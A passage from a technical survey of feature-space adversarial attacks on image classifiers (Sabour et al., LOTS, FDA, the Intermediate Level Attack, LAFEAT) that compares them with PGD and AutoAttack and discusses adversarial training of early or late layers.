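At 10/255 the attack removed 88% of the distance at FC7 but only 34% at Conv2. It also worked on the random network, and when the random weights were orthogonal, the FC7 ratios were almost the same as for the trained network. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the weakness may come from the network's architecture and not only from its training.

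The predictions usually followed the representations. In a test with 100 random pairs at layer FC7, with a perturbation limit of 10/255, no adversarial image kept the source's class and 95% received the guide's. On five other networks, between 97% and 100% received the guide's class.

A small distance to the guide doesn't prove that a representation looks natural, because it could lie in a nearby region that no real image reaches. Sabour and colleagues tested this in several ways:

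- **Neighbours.** In 71% of the pairs on Caffenet, the adversarial image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7.
- **Local shape.** They fitted a flat Gaussian model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, then scored the adversarial image, the other five neighbours and some more distant ones. The adversarial images fitted the model well. Images made by attacking the output did not fit a similar model around their own nearest neighbour.
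- **Directions.** They compared the directions from the guide to its neighbours with the directions from the adversarial image to the same neighbours. This test does not assume that the region is flat, and it gave a similar result.
- **Reconstruction.** They used a separate method to rebuild an image from each representation. At the attacked layer and above, the rebuilt images looked like the guide. At lower layers they looked more like the source.

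They also compared which units were active. At FC7, of the units active in either the source image or the feature adversary, 12% were active in both, compared with 39% for an image made by attacking the output. At the fifth convolutional layer, the figures were 33% and 70%. The two attacks therefore change a network's internal activations quite differently. This does not make the feature adversary better at causing errors, because these networks had no adversarial training, and attacks on the output also fool such networks almost every time.

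A single linear approximation was not enough to find these images, so an attacker has to recompute the gradient as the image changes. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the ratio never fell below about 0.8. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear may therefore not apply here.

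The attack was less reliable on small images. With LeNet, a small network, it worked on some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but others needed such a large budget that traces of the guide became visible. This may be because the attacker has far fewer values to adjust, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 and Caffenet's input has 154,587. Adversarial training would presumably make matching even harder. The ratios in the table are therefore a poor basis for predicting how well the attack would work on a robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255.

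### Objectives without a guide image

The target of the match does not have to be the representation of an actual image. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, allowed any vector $t$ and reduced

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

Layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS) divides the gradient by its largest entry, so that the pixel value with the largest gradient changes by one level per step and the others by less. It stops when the representation is close enough to the target or the network gives the desired answer. If neither happens within 500 steps, the attempt counts as a failure.

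Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on a face recognition network trained on 2,622 people. They used each person's average representation over up to 50 photos as a target, and tried to make photos of twelve people pass as each of the other people in the dataset. Matching the average representation fooled the classifier in about 98.3% of attempts, compared with about 98.4% for matching the desired output. For ten of the twelve people, the changes were on average slightly less visible when the attack used the representation.

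LOTS succeeded every time against systems that recognise a face by measuring how far its representation is from a stored average. This is to be expected, because the attack reduces almost exactly the distance that these systems measure. LOTS is designed for the network under attack and needs only a target vector, but it sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. A researcher would have to add the projection step from PGD to measure robustness at 8/255 with it.

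An attacker with no target at all can push the representation away from its original value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

Moving an image's representation away from its original value requires only the source image and access to the network. The attack uses a random start because at $\delta = 0$ the difference between the representations is zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD doesn't move. The software library WIBE includes an attack of this type with a random start, 200 steps and budgets of 2/255 to 8/255. Such an attack treats all directions in representation space alike, so it may produce a large change that doesn't affect the prediction.

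The Feature Disruptive Attack, by Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, is more selective. A convolutional layer computes several activations for each position in the image, one per filter. Ganeshan and colleagues assumed that activations above the average for their position support the current prediction and that those below it do not. The attack lowers the first group and raises the second by maximising

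$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \left( \log \|a_{\text{low}}(x+\delta)\|_2 - \log \|a_{\text{high}}(x+\delta)\|_2 \right)$$

The original image determines which activations belong to which group. If a position has activations of 9, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 3, so the attack tries to reduce the 9 and increase the other three. It needs neither a guide nor a label, and it uses every layer with a nonlinear function. The attack assumes that high activations support the prediction. Ganeshan and colleagues admit that this isn't always true, but found the assumption good enough in practice.

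They compared FDA with PGD on ImageNet networks, giving both attacks the same budget and only five steps. The table shows the percentage of images whose predicted class changed. The PGD column gives the better result from its cross-entropy and margin versions.

| Network | Budget | PGD | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4/255 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 4/255 | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| PNASNet-Large | 4/255 | 92.6 | 99.0 |
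| Inception-ResNet, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Network trained with adversarial logit pairing | 8/255 | 87.2 | 80.0 |

FDA did better than PGD on some networks and worse on others, including one of the two adversarially trained networks in the table. Ganeshan and colleagues blame vanishing gradients for PGD's weaker results on the deeper networks. If they are right, PGD might match FDA with more steps or a loss that doesn't depend on the size of the logits, so the comparison doesn't show that the internal objective was necessary. Five steps of PGD changed the prediction for at least 87% of images on every network, so none of them was very robust.

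FDA has a clearer advantage over PGD when another system uses the classifier's representations. Ganeshan and colleagues computed adversarial images on an ImageNet classifier and gave them to a captioning system built from a further-trained copy of that classifier. A standard score for caption quality fell from 103.2 to 48.0 with PGD and to 4.9 with FDA. Captions for pure noise scored 2.8.

### Objectives for transfer

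Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one used to compute them. Black-box attackers can exploit this property, called transfer, by building an attack on their own network and trying it on somebody else's. Several attacks on representations were designed to transfer, on the theory that different networks learn similar internal features.

*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, presents the Activation Attack, which moves an image's representation towards that of an image from another class. The attack's objective is essentially the same as Sabour and colleagues'. Each of its ten steps follows the sign of a running total of past gradients, which smooths out changes in direction. Each step is a tenth of the budget, so the attack cannot exceed it and needs no projection.

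The attack requires a collection of possible guide images. For CIFAR-10, Inkawhich and colleagues kept 100 per class. For each source image, they picked a wrong class at random, then chose the guide from that class with the representation farthest from the source's.

A ResNet misclassified 91.5% of the examples computed on a DenseNet with a budget of 0.07, about 18/255, and assigned the chosen wrong class to 75.1%. The best attack on the output achieved 84.1% and 42.5%. On ImageNet, the attack raised the error rate from 47.8% to 80.6%, but the ResNet chose the intended class only 2.6% of the time. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* criticises the method for depending on a single, carefully selected guide. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, a follow-up by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, changed representations at several layers at once.

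The Intermediate Level Attack, by Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, needs an existing adversarial example $x'$ instead of a guide. It treats the change that $x'$ causes in the representation as a direction, then starts again from the original image and tries to go further that way:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \left(\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\right)\cdot\left(\phi(x') - \phi(x)\right)$$

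A second version has separate terms for the size and direction of the change, and a weight that sets their balance. In most of Huang and colleagues' tests, $x'$ came from an attack on the output, so the method extends such attacks. They also describe an earlier transfer attack, TAP, which pushes the representations at all layers away from their original values.

Later work kept the same basic idea. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) uses a range of changes in the representation instead of one. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines the two stages into one, because in the two-stage version the final change inevitably drifts from the direction it is supposed to follow.

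### Choosing the layer and the guide

The best layer for transfer may not be the best for attacking the network itself. Huang and colleagues computed examples on a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255. They compared 20 steps of an ordinary output attack with 10 steps of the same attack followed by 10 steps of theirs. The table shows the remaining accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

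| Attack | ResNet used to compute the examples | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Output attack | 3.3% | 45.8% |
| Intermediate Level Attack, best layer for transfer | 7.6% | 27.7% |
| Intermediate Level Attack, best layer for the ResNet | 1.8% | not reported |

On the ResNet itself, the attack was weaker than the ordinary one when it used the layer that worked best for transfer, but slightly stronger when it used a later layer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the part of the network after a late layer is closer to linear, so a fixed direction in the representation is a better guide to where the prediction changes. A layer chosen from the transfer literature may therefore be a poor choice for measuring a network's own robustness.

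No single layer is best, even for transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results from a late layer of the DenseNet but a middle layer of VGG19. On ImageNet, the DenseNet's early and middle layers worked better. Distances at different layers are also not directly comparable, because one layer may have many more activations than another, or much larger ones. The practical solution is to try several layers and check the final prediction each time.

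The same applies to guides. Sabour and colleagues could use random pairs of source and guide images because their attack nearly always worked, but on a robust network one guide may be much easier to match than another. Trying several guides from each wrong class resembles a multi-targeted attack. A fair comparison would therefore give the output attack a similar number of restarts and target classes.

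### Three meanings of "feature-space attack"

A feature adversary changes the input to reach an objective defined on the network's internal activations. As long as the attack puts a hard limit on the size of that change, the changed input stays within the usual perturbation budget, and any error it causes is valid evidence against robustness.

The phrase can also mean a latent perturbation, which is a vector $u$ added directly to the activations to give $g(\phi(x)+u)$. Every feature adversary corresponds to a latent perturbation $u = \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)$, but the reverse is not true. Caffenet's Conv2 layer has 186,624 activations and the network's input has only 154,587 values, so the representations of all possible images fill almost none of the space at that layer. Most latent perturbations there match no image, let alone one within the budget. A network can therefore fail under a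 latent perturbation and still be robust to every allowed change of the input. Latent perturbations are still useful for training, and latent adversarial training is based on them.

In the third sense, "feature" means something a person would recognise, such as colour or style. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes "semantic adversarial examples" made by turning images into photographic negatives. The network fails to recognise objects that people still can. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation* (2020) uses "feature" in its title for this kind of attack. Such changes can far exceed the usual budget of 8 levels per pixel. For example, a negative turns a pixel value of 20 into 235, a change of 215 levels. An error on a negative is a real weakness, but it does not measure robustness at 8/255.

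### Two borderline cases

An attack that matches the guide's logits instead of its hidden activations is an output-loss attack, not a feature adversary. Although the logits are also a layer of activations, the objective depends only on the network's final output. Rozsa and colleagues likewise describe LOTS as a conventional attack when it targets a chosen output.

The distinction matters even between neighbouring layers. If $h$ and $h_g$ are the final hidden representations of the two images, and $W$ is the matrix of weights that turns them into logits, the squared distance between the logits is

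$$\|W(h - h_g)\|_2^2$$

Caffenet has 4,096 activations at FC7 and 1,000 logits, so $h$ can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any logit. Matching FC7 can use up the budget on those directions, which matching the logits ignores. One of Sabour and colleagues' failed cases was a Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles, where matching the logits worked easily but matching FC7 often did not. They suspected that the retraining had distorted the representation, so that distance at FC7 was no longer a useful objective.

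The other case uses an auxiliary classifier $c$, a small classifier trained to predict the class from a hidden layer. The attacker raises the loss of $c$, $L(c(\phi(x+\delta)), y)$. This attack is a feature adversary because the loss depends on the hidden representation and not on the network's own output. Like an output-loss attack, it uses class labels and cross-entropy. It needs labelled data to train $c$ but no guide.

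An error by the auxiliary classifier alone does not count as a successful attack, since the network may still classify the image correctly. Some attackers add the auxiliary loss to the network's ordinary loss, which combines a feature attack with an ordinary one. To find out how much the hidden layer contributed, they would have to rerun the attack without the auxiliary loss.

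## Why an attack on representations can find errors that an output-loss attack misses

A feature adversary and an output-loss attack with the same budget search the same set of images, so the output-loss attack could find any misclassified image that the feature adversary finds. A perfect search with a margin loss would always find an error if one existed in that set.

In practice, an attack's search can miss errors that exist. A feature adversary follows different gradients from an output-loss attack, so it can succeed on images where the output-loss attack gets stuck.

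### A toy network

Consider a network with two input values, one hidden activation $h$ and two logits:

$$h = x_1 + 10x_2, \qquad z = (100h,\ -100h)$$

The network predicts the first class when $h$ is positive and the second when $h$ is negative. The input $A = (0.5, 0.05)$ has $h = 1$ and belongs to the first class. The attacker may change each input value by at most 0.1.

The logits at $A$ are 100 and −100, so the network gives the wrong class a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The usual 32-bit arithmetic has no positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the wrong class's probability to exactly 0 and the right class's to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so PGD started at $A$ never moves.

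If a guide input has $h = -1$, the feature adversary minimises $(h+1)^2$, whose gradient at $A$ is $(4, 40)$. Both entries are positive, so a step of size 0.1 lowers both values, giving $(0.4, -0.05)$. There $h = 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, the logits are −10 and 10, and the network predicts the wrong class.

An attack on the output can also find the error that the feature adversary found. The cross-entropy attack missed it only because its gradient rounded to zero. The margin loss is $-200h$, with gradient $(-200, -2000)$, and PGD on that loss steps to the same point as the feature adversary. Dividing the logits by 100 would fix the cross-entropy attack, as would 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent $10^{-87}$. Random restarts would also help, because about one random start in four has $h$ below 0.5, where the gradient is large enough to survive rounding.

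A small change to the network makes an attack on the margin loss fail as well. If the last layer outputs logits of $(1, -1)$ whenever $h$ is positive and $(-1, 1)$ otherwise, every loss on the output has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so rescaling the logits no longer helps. The feature adversary still reaches $(0.4, -0.05)$, because its gradient does not pass through the last layer. An attack without gradients could also find an error, probably within a few hundred random guesses, because the network misclassifies one eightieth of the allowed inputs.

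The later layers of an ordinary classifier can still make the gradient small or erratic, even though its last layer has no such step. An attack on an earlier layer avoids those later layers.

### When imitation changes the label

The toy attack covered only about half of the distance to the guide, from $h = 1$ to $h = -0.1$ when the guide was at −1. At the last hidden layer, the weights of the logits determine how close a match has to be. A similar condition holds at any layer if no logit can change by more than $L$ times the change in the representation:

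$$|g_i(r) - g_i(r')| \le L\,\|r - r'\|$$

A function with this property is called $L$-Lipschitz. Let the guide have representation $r_g$, and let its predicted class $a$ lead every other class by at least $m$. If the adversarial image has a representation $r$ at distance $d$ from $r_g$, then:

1. The logit of class $a$ is at most $Ld$ lower than it is for the guide.
2. The logit of any other class is at most $Ld$ higher.
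3. Class $a$ therefore still leads by at least $m - 2Ld$.

The network must predict the guide's class whenever

$$d < \frac{m}{2L}$$

In the toy network, $L$ is 100 and the guide's logits are −100 and 100, so $m$ is 200 and the threshold is 1. The adversarial input is at distance 0.9, just below the threshold. The prediction changes at $h = 0$, which is at distance exactly 1, so the threshold could not be any larger here.

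In a deep network, the threshold is often far too small to be useful. If five later layers could each double a distance, $L$ could be as large as 32, and a guide with a margin of 8 would guarantee success only within a distance of 0.125. An attack on an early layer leaves more layers that could enlarge the remaining distance, and it may also match the guide's representation less closely, as Sabour and colleagues found.

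The budget also limits how close the attacker can get. If the representation can move by at most $\rho$ and the guide is at distance $D$, the remaining distance is at least $D - \rho$. In the toy network, $D$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 1.1, which leaves 0.9. Adversarial training tends to reduce $\rho$, so a guide that was close enough before training may be out of reach afterwards.

Beyond the threshold, an attack on the representation may still succeed, but much of the change it makes may not affect the prediction. Suppose a representation has two activations, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the class depends only on whether $r_1$ is positive. The source is at $(1, 0)$ and the guide is at $(-1, 10)$. If the attacker can move the representation by 2 in any direction, moving it straight toward the guide takes it to about $(0.61, 1.96)$. This reduces the distance to the guide from 10.2 to 8.2, but the prediction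 is still correct. An attack on the output would change only $r_1$ and reach $(-1, 0)$, which is misclassified.

Matching a guide's representation can be a worse objective than the output loss even when its gradients are good. An attack that uses class labels can concentrate on the directions that matter for the prediction.

### How LAFEAT works

The LAFEAT attack (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) applies class labels to a hidden layer by combining a small classifier on that layer with the network's own output. The network stays fixed.

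1. **Train auxiliary classifiers.** After each residual block (a group of layers with a skip connection), the attacker adds a classifier. It averages each channel over all positions in the image and passes the averages through one linear layer to get a logit for each class. Ordinary training on unchanged images adjusts only this new layer.
2. **Choose a block.** The attacker tries each block together with the output and keeps the one that gives the strongest attack. For most networks this was the second-to-last block, so Yu and colleagues suggest skipping the search to save time. On one network, the sixth block from the end was the weakest.
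3. **Rescale and combine the logits.** For each set of logits, let $\sigma$ be the correct class's lead over its strongest rival. The attacker divides each set by its own $\sigma$ and mixes them with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$z = w\,\frac{z_{\text{hidden}}}{\sigma_{\text{hidden}}} + (1-w)\,\frac{z_{\text{output}}}{\sigma_{\text{output}}}$$

4. **Take a step.** The attacker raises the cross-entropy of the mixed logits. The step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks linearly, so with a budget of 8 and 100 steps it goes from 16 levels down to 0.16. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, to smooth out changes in direction.
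5. **Check both classifiers.** If the network is wrong, the attack has succeeded and stops. If only the auxiliary classifier is wrong, $w$ becomes zero for that step and the attack concentrates on the output.
6. **Try again.** Images that survive get further attempts with other values of $w$. The strongest version also aims for each wrong class in turn.

Yu and colleagues call the loss with this division by $\sigma$ a surrogate loss, and they introduced it because the gradient of cross-entropy easily rounds to zero. It would make PGD work on the toy network without using the hidden layer. If the attacker treats $\sigma$ as a constant while computing the gradient, the logits at $A$ become 0.5 and −0.5, and the wrong class has a probability of 0.27 instead of $10^{-87}$. If LAFEAT outperforms PGD, the reason could therefore be the hidden layer, this rescaling or one of the other improvements.

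### Attacks on single blocks

Before building the full attack, Yu and colleagues tried a simpler one that ignores the network's output. It runs PGD for 100 steps on the loss of one auxiliary classifier, then checks whether the whole network misclassifies the result. In an undefended network, attacking the 17th convolutional layer with ten PGD steps disturbed activations throughout the later layers and caused wrong predictions.

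They then attacked seven defended CIFAR-10 networks one block at a time. The defences were neural level sets, feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible adversarial training, manifold regularisation, prototype conformity loss and stylized adversarial defence. Networks that had seemed robust to PGD attacks on the output could fail badly when the attack targeted a hidden block, and adversarial examples computed on an early block often fooled the whole network.

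Yu and colleagues suggest that PGD may have failed because it treats the network as a single function from image to logits. But their comparison used PGD with ordinary cross-entropy, the loss that fails on the toy network. An auxiliary classifier has its own logits, which may be small enough to give a useful gradient when the network's own logits do not. AutoAttack also uses only the network's output, so its results help to separate these explanations.

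### LAFEAT against AutoAttack

The table gives accuracy under attack for the seven defences and, in the first three rows, for more conventional adversarially trained networks. The Carmon network and Atzmon and colleagues' neural level sets network are the ones Croce and Hein tested. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed version. Budgets are 8/255 or very close to it.

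| Network or defence | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.17 | 59.53 | 59.42 |
| TRADES | 55.50 | 53.08 | 52.98 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.44 | 43.41 | 43.29 |
| Neural level sets | 79.83 | 40.22 | 39.81 |
| Feature scattering | 69.01 | 36.64 | 36.02 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13 | 36.45 | 35.24 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.93 | 34.22 | 33.39 |
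| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68 | 13.42 | 11.16 |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68 | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 19.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

On the seven special defences, accuracy was 19 to 76 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. LAFEAT lowered it by only another 0.2 to 2.3 points. A better attack on the output could therefore find most of the errors that PGD missed.

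LAFEAT lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 24 networks that Yu and colleagues tested, 20 on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. It also needed less computation, at most 6,000 passes through the network per image compared with AutoAttack's 8,300. On the 13 CIFAR-10 networks outside the group of seven, accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.37 percentage points lower under LAFEAT than under AutoAttack. For the Carmon network the difference was 0.11 points, so at least 11 of the 10,000 test images survived AutoAttack but not LAFEAT. A version of LAFEAT with up to 100,000 passes per image lowered accuracy by at most another 0.10 points.

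Yu and colleagues also compared the speed of an untargeted version of LAFEAT with that of APGD on the DLR loss, giving each 1,000 steps in total. On four networks, LAFEAT matched APGD's result from all its restarts in 4 to 160 steps. This comparison again does not separate the effect of using the hidden layer from that of LAFEAT's other improvements.

### How much the hidden layer contributes

To separate these effects, Yu and colleagues tested every combination of four techniques: the hidden layer, the surrogate loss, the shrinking step size and multiple target classes. For each combination, they counted how many of the 14 defences the attack beat AutoAttack on.

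| Other techniques in use | Without the hidden layer | With the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Surrogate loss | 0 | 4 |
| Step schedule | 1 | 5 |
| Multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Surrogate loss and step schedule | 5 | 8 |
| Surrogate loss and multiple targets | 2 | 7 |
| Step schedule and multiple targets | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Adding the hidden layer helped in every row, so LAFEAT's success did not come only from its better loss and step sizes. Yu and colleagues report that adding the hidden layer always lowered average accuracy more than adding any other available technique. But an attack on the output that used only the other three techniques beat AutoAttack on nine of the 14 defences.

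It is hard to judge from this test how much the hidden layer contributed, for two reasons. First, the attacks that used it also tried several values of the weight $w$, which gave them extra attempts, and Yu and colleagues do not mention giving the other versions as many restarts to match. Second, the 14 defences include all seven special ones. On those networks, a single technique that gets around a bad gradient can lower accuracy by tens of points, and drops that large may dominate the average.

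Another experiment gives a clearer answer for ordinary adversarial training. Yu and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network in the standard way, with seven PGD steps per batch, and attacked it with and without the hidden layer:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.06% |
| LAFEAT without the hidden layer | 41.21% |
| LAFEAT with the hidden layer | 41.05% |

The full attack found 6.01 points more errors than PGD. Of these points, 5.85 came from the other techniques and 0.16 from the hidden layer. On a second network, whose auxiliary classifiers were also used in adversarial training, the hidden layer contributed 0.24 points. Someone who compared only PGD with the full attack might have credited the hidden layer with about six points.

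The same problem affects their results on pruning, which removes most of a network's weights to make it smaller. On networks from the HYDRA method, the gap between the published accuracy and LAFEAT's result grew from 3.26 points with no pruning to 4.57 points with 99% of the weights removed. Yu and colleagues conclude that attacks on the whole model may overestimate the robustness of compressed networks. But the published figures came from 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, so the growing gap could equally be due to the loss or the step sizes. Attributing it to the hidden layers would require testing LAFEAT without its hidden layer on the same networks.

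In *LAFIT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2024) continue this line of work with their second method for evaluating defences through latent features, which they present as efficient and reliable.

### Feature scattering and its later results

One of the seven defences uses an attack on the network's features during training. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, wanted to avoid computing perturbations from the correct label. They worried that such perturbations can reveal the label, so that the network learns to predict it from the perturbation rather than the image.

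Their method works on a whole batch of images at once. It makes a randomly perturbed copy of each image, then compares the network's features for every original with those for every copy. The cost of pairing original $i$ with copy $j$ is one minus the cosine similarity of their features:

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{f(x_i)\cdot f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|\,\|f(x'_j)\|}$$

The total distance between the two sets is the cost of the cheapest overall matching:

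$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the share of original $i$ that goes to copy $j$, and each original and each copy must be fully used. This is an optimal transport problem, which Zhang and Wang solve approximately. The attack takes one step of size $\epsilon$ to increase $\mathcal{D}$, and the network then trains on the copies with their correct labels.

Suppose there are two images, and matching each original with its own copy costs 0.1 and 0.2, while matching each with the other's copy costs 0.8 and 0.7. Each image has half the weight, so the distance is 0.15. If the two copies exchanged features, the lowest-cost matching would pair each original with the other's copy, and the distance would still be 0.15. To increase it, the copies must move away from the whole set of originals.

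$f$ is the network up to its softmax function, so despite its name, the method appears to work on the logits. If so, the training attack is not strictly a feature adversary, although it uses no labels.

Zhang and Wang's results on CIFAR-10 looked excellent. They reported the following accuracies at a budget of 8/255. The CW columns show accuracy under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 20 steps | CW, 100 steps |
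|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.7 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 60.6 |

Changing the loss had already given one warning sign, since it lowered the feature-scattering network's accuracy by eight points but made almost no difference to the network with standard adversarial training. The extra steps lowered accuracy by only about two points with either loss, which could easily have been mistaken for a plateau. When Zhang and Wang tried adversarial examples computed on other networks, accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher, which they took as evidence that the network had not merely learned to produce bad gradients.

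AutoAttack later reduced accuracy from the claimed 60.6% to 36.64%, and the longest LAFEAT run reduced it to 35.94%. AutoAttack's attacks on the output therefore account for 23.96 of the 24.66 points between the claim and LAFEAT's figure, and LAFEAT lowered accuracy by only another 0.70 points.

### How hidden layers move under each attack

In *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues argue that LAFEAT succeeds because PGD searches too narrow a set of perturbations, and networks trained with PGD remain weak outside that set.

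Their first piece of evidence comes from small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of adversarial training. They ran PGD for 100 steps and, after each step, measured the cosine similarity at every layer between the shift in the representation, $\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)$, and the gradient of the output loss with respect to that layer's activations. The average similarity was positive at every layer and every step, so the representations moved partly in the direction that raises the output loss.

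That is roughly what one would expect of any successful attack on the output. For small changes,

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \nabla_\phi L \cdot \left(\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\right)$$

If PGD raises the loss, the left side is positive, so the shift must have positive similarity with the gradient. Measuring this similarity confirms that the output loss influences the hidden layers, but it doesn't show whether PGD missed any errors.

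For their second test, Jin and colleagues computed the average representation of each class at each layer. They then measured the share of test images that lay closest to their own class's average, which they called clustering accuracy. On unchanged images, it rose with depth to about the network's ordinary accuracy. Under PGD, it still ended close to the ordinary accuracy. Under LAFEAT, the hidden representations stayed closer to the right classes than under PGD, and the last convolutional layer's output changed less on average, yet the network made more mistakes.

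Jin and colleagues conclude that LAFEAT finds perturbations in a blind zone of adversarial training, and they designed a training method to cover it. The smaller shifts may have a simpler explanation. LAFEAT stops as soon as the network is wrong, while standard PGD keeps raising the loss after the first error. An image that has only just crossed into the wrong class would have a less distorted representation than one that PGD has pushed further. To rule this out, they would need to compare LAFEAT with an output-loss attack that also stops at its first success.

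Their accuracy figures suggest a larger advantage for LAFEAT than Yu and colleagues found. These are the results for the small ResNets, where MART and AWP are two further variants of adversarial training:

| Training | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.75 | 38.02 | 37.05 |
| TRADES | 44.88 | 43.38 | 42.02 |
| MART | 44.68 | 44.36 | 40.14 |
| AWP | 47.07 | 47.36 | 46.14 |

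LAFEAT beat AutoAttack by about 1.0 to 4.2 points here, but the AutoAttack figures look too high. On the AWP network, AutoAttack did worse than PGD, which is surprising because AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD. On the MART network, it beat PGD by only 0.3 points, whereas Yu and colleagues found a 6.3-point gain on another network trained in the same way. If Jin and colleagues ran a weakened form of AutoAttack, much of LAFEAT's apparent advantage would disappear. The gaps of around a tenth of a point that Yu and colleagues measured on conventional networks are a more reliable guide to that advantage.

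### A network on which feature attacks did worse than PGD

Feature attacks can also be clearly weaker than ordinary ones. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) built an adversarially trained network that adds random noise to its last hidden representation and takes a vote over 100 noisy copies. They tested it with several attacks on that representation, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. The network can refuse to classify an image, but the figures below are for tests with that option turned off.

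| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Match a guide, KL divergence | 58.5% |
| Match a guide, squared distance | 59.2% |
| Move away from the original, KL divergence | 62.7% |
| Move away from the original, squared distance | 62.9% |
| PGD on the output | 53.3% |
| Six output-loss attacks together | 50.4% |

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it applies here because the noise turns each representation into a distribution. The attacks with a guide tried one random image from each of the ten classes and counted the worst result for the network, but the best of them still left accuracy 5.2 points higher than PGD on the output did. Attacks that only pushed the representation away from its starting point were weaker still, as one would expect if much of that movement had no effect on the prediction.

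This network was an especially hard target for feature attacks because its training penalized any difference between the representations of an image and its adversarial version, and these attacks try to create that difference. A network whose hidden layers had no such protection might give a different result. Addepalli and colleagues also report each attack's accuracy separately, so the network may have misclassified a few images under a feature attack that it classified correctly under all six output-loss attacks.

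## Adversarial training of early or late layers only

If only a few layers made a network vulnerable, adversarially training those layers alone would make the whole network robust. Researchers have tested this by training a network twice, the second time with some layers frozen. The outcome depends on which layers they retrain and which part they train last.

### The freeze-and-retrain experiment

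The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network, either on clean images or on adversarial examples.
2. Choose a cut-off point and freeze the weights on one side of it.
3. Reinitialise the layers on the other side, which means replacing their weights with new random values.
4. Train the reinitialised layers, usually on the kind of images that the first training did not use.
5. Attack the finished network as a whole.

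Without step 3, the unfrozen layers would start from weights learned in the first kind of training and might keep some of its effects. If step 4 uses adversarial examples, the attack's gradient passes through every layer, but training updates only the unfrozen weights.

A frozen layer can still change a little if it uses batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of activations by its mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. For use at test time, the layer also keeps running averages of the mean and variance. These averages are not weights, so freezing the weights does not fix them, and clean and adversarial images produce different averages. Bakiskan and colleagues let the averages in frozen layers keep updating, because fixing them would have made retraining much harder, and reset the averages in the layers they retrained.

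### Retraining one end of the network

Siddiqui and Breuel split four networks into six modules each, from the first layer to the final classifier. Two were ResNets and two were VGG networks, an older design without skip connections. They used three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, which is much larger, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with large images.

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the researchers trained with seven PGD steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Half the images in each adversarial retraining batch were clean, to preserve ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet they tested only ResNet-50, which they trained with a single step from a random start, a budget of 4/255 and no clean images. They published the results as graphs, which show the pattern more clearly than the exact values.

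On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the late layers on top of early layers trained on clean images did not make the networks robust, while adversarially retraining the early layers gave most of the benefit. In the reverse experiment, retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on unchanged images.

They then moved the cut-off through ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer gave the largest single gain, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. They also tried every combination of modules, in case some mixture of early and late ones worked better than a single cut-off, but no combination did well without the initial modules.

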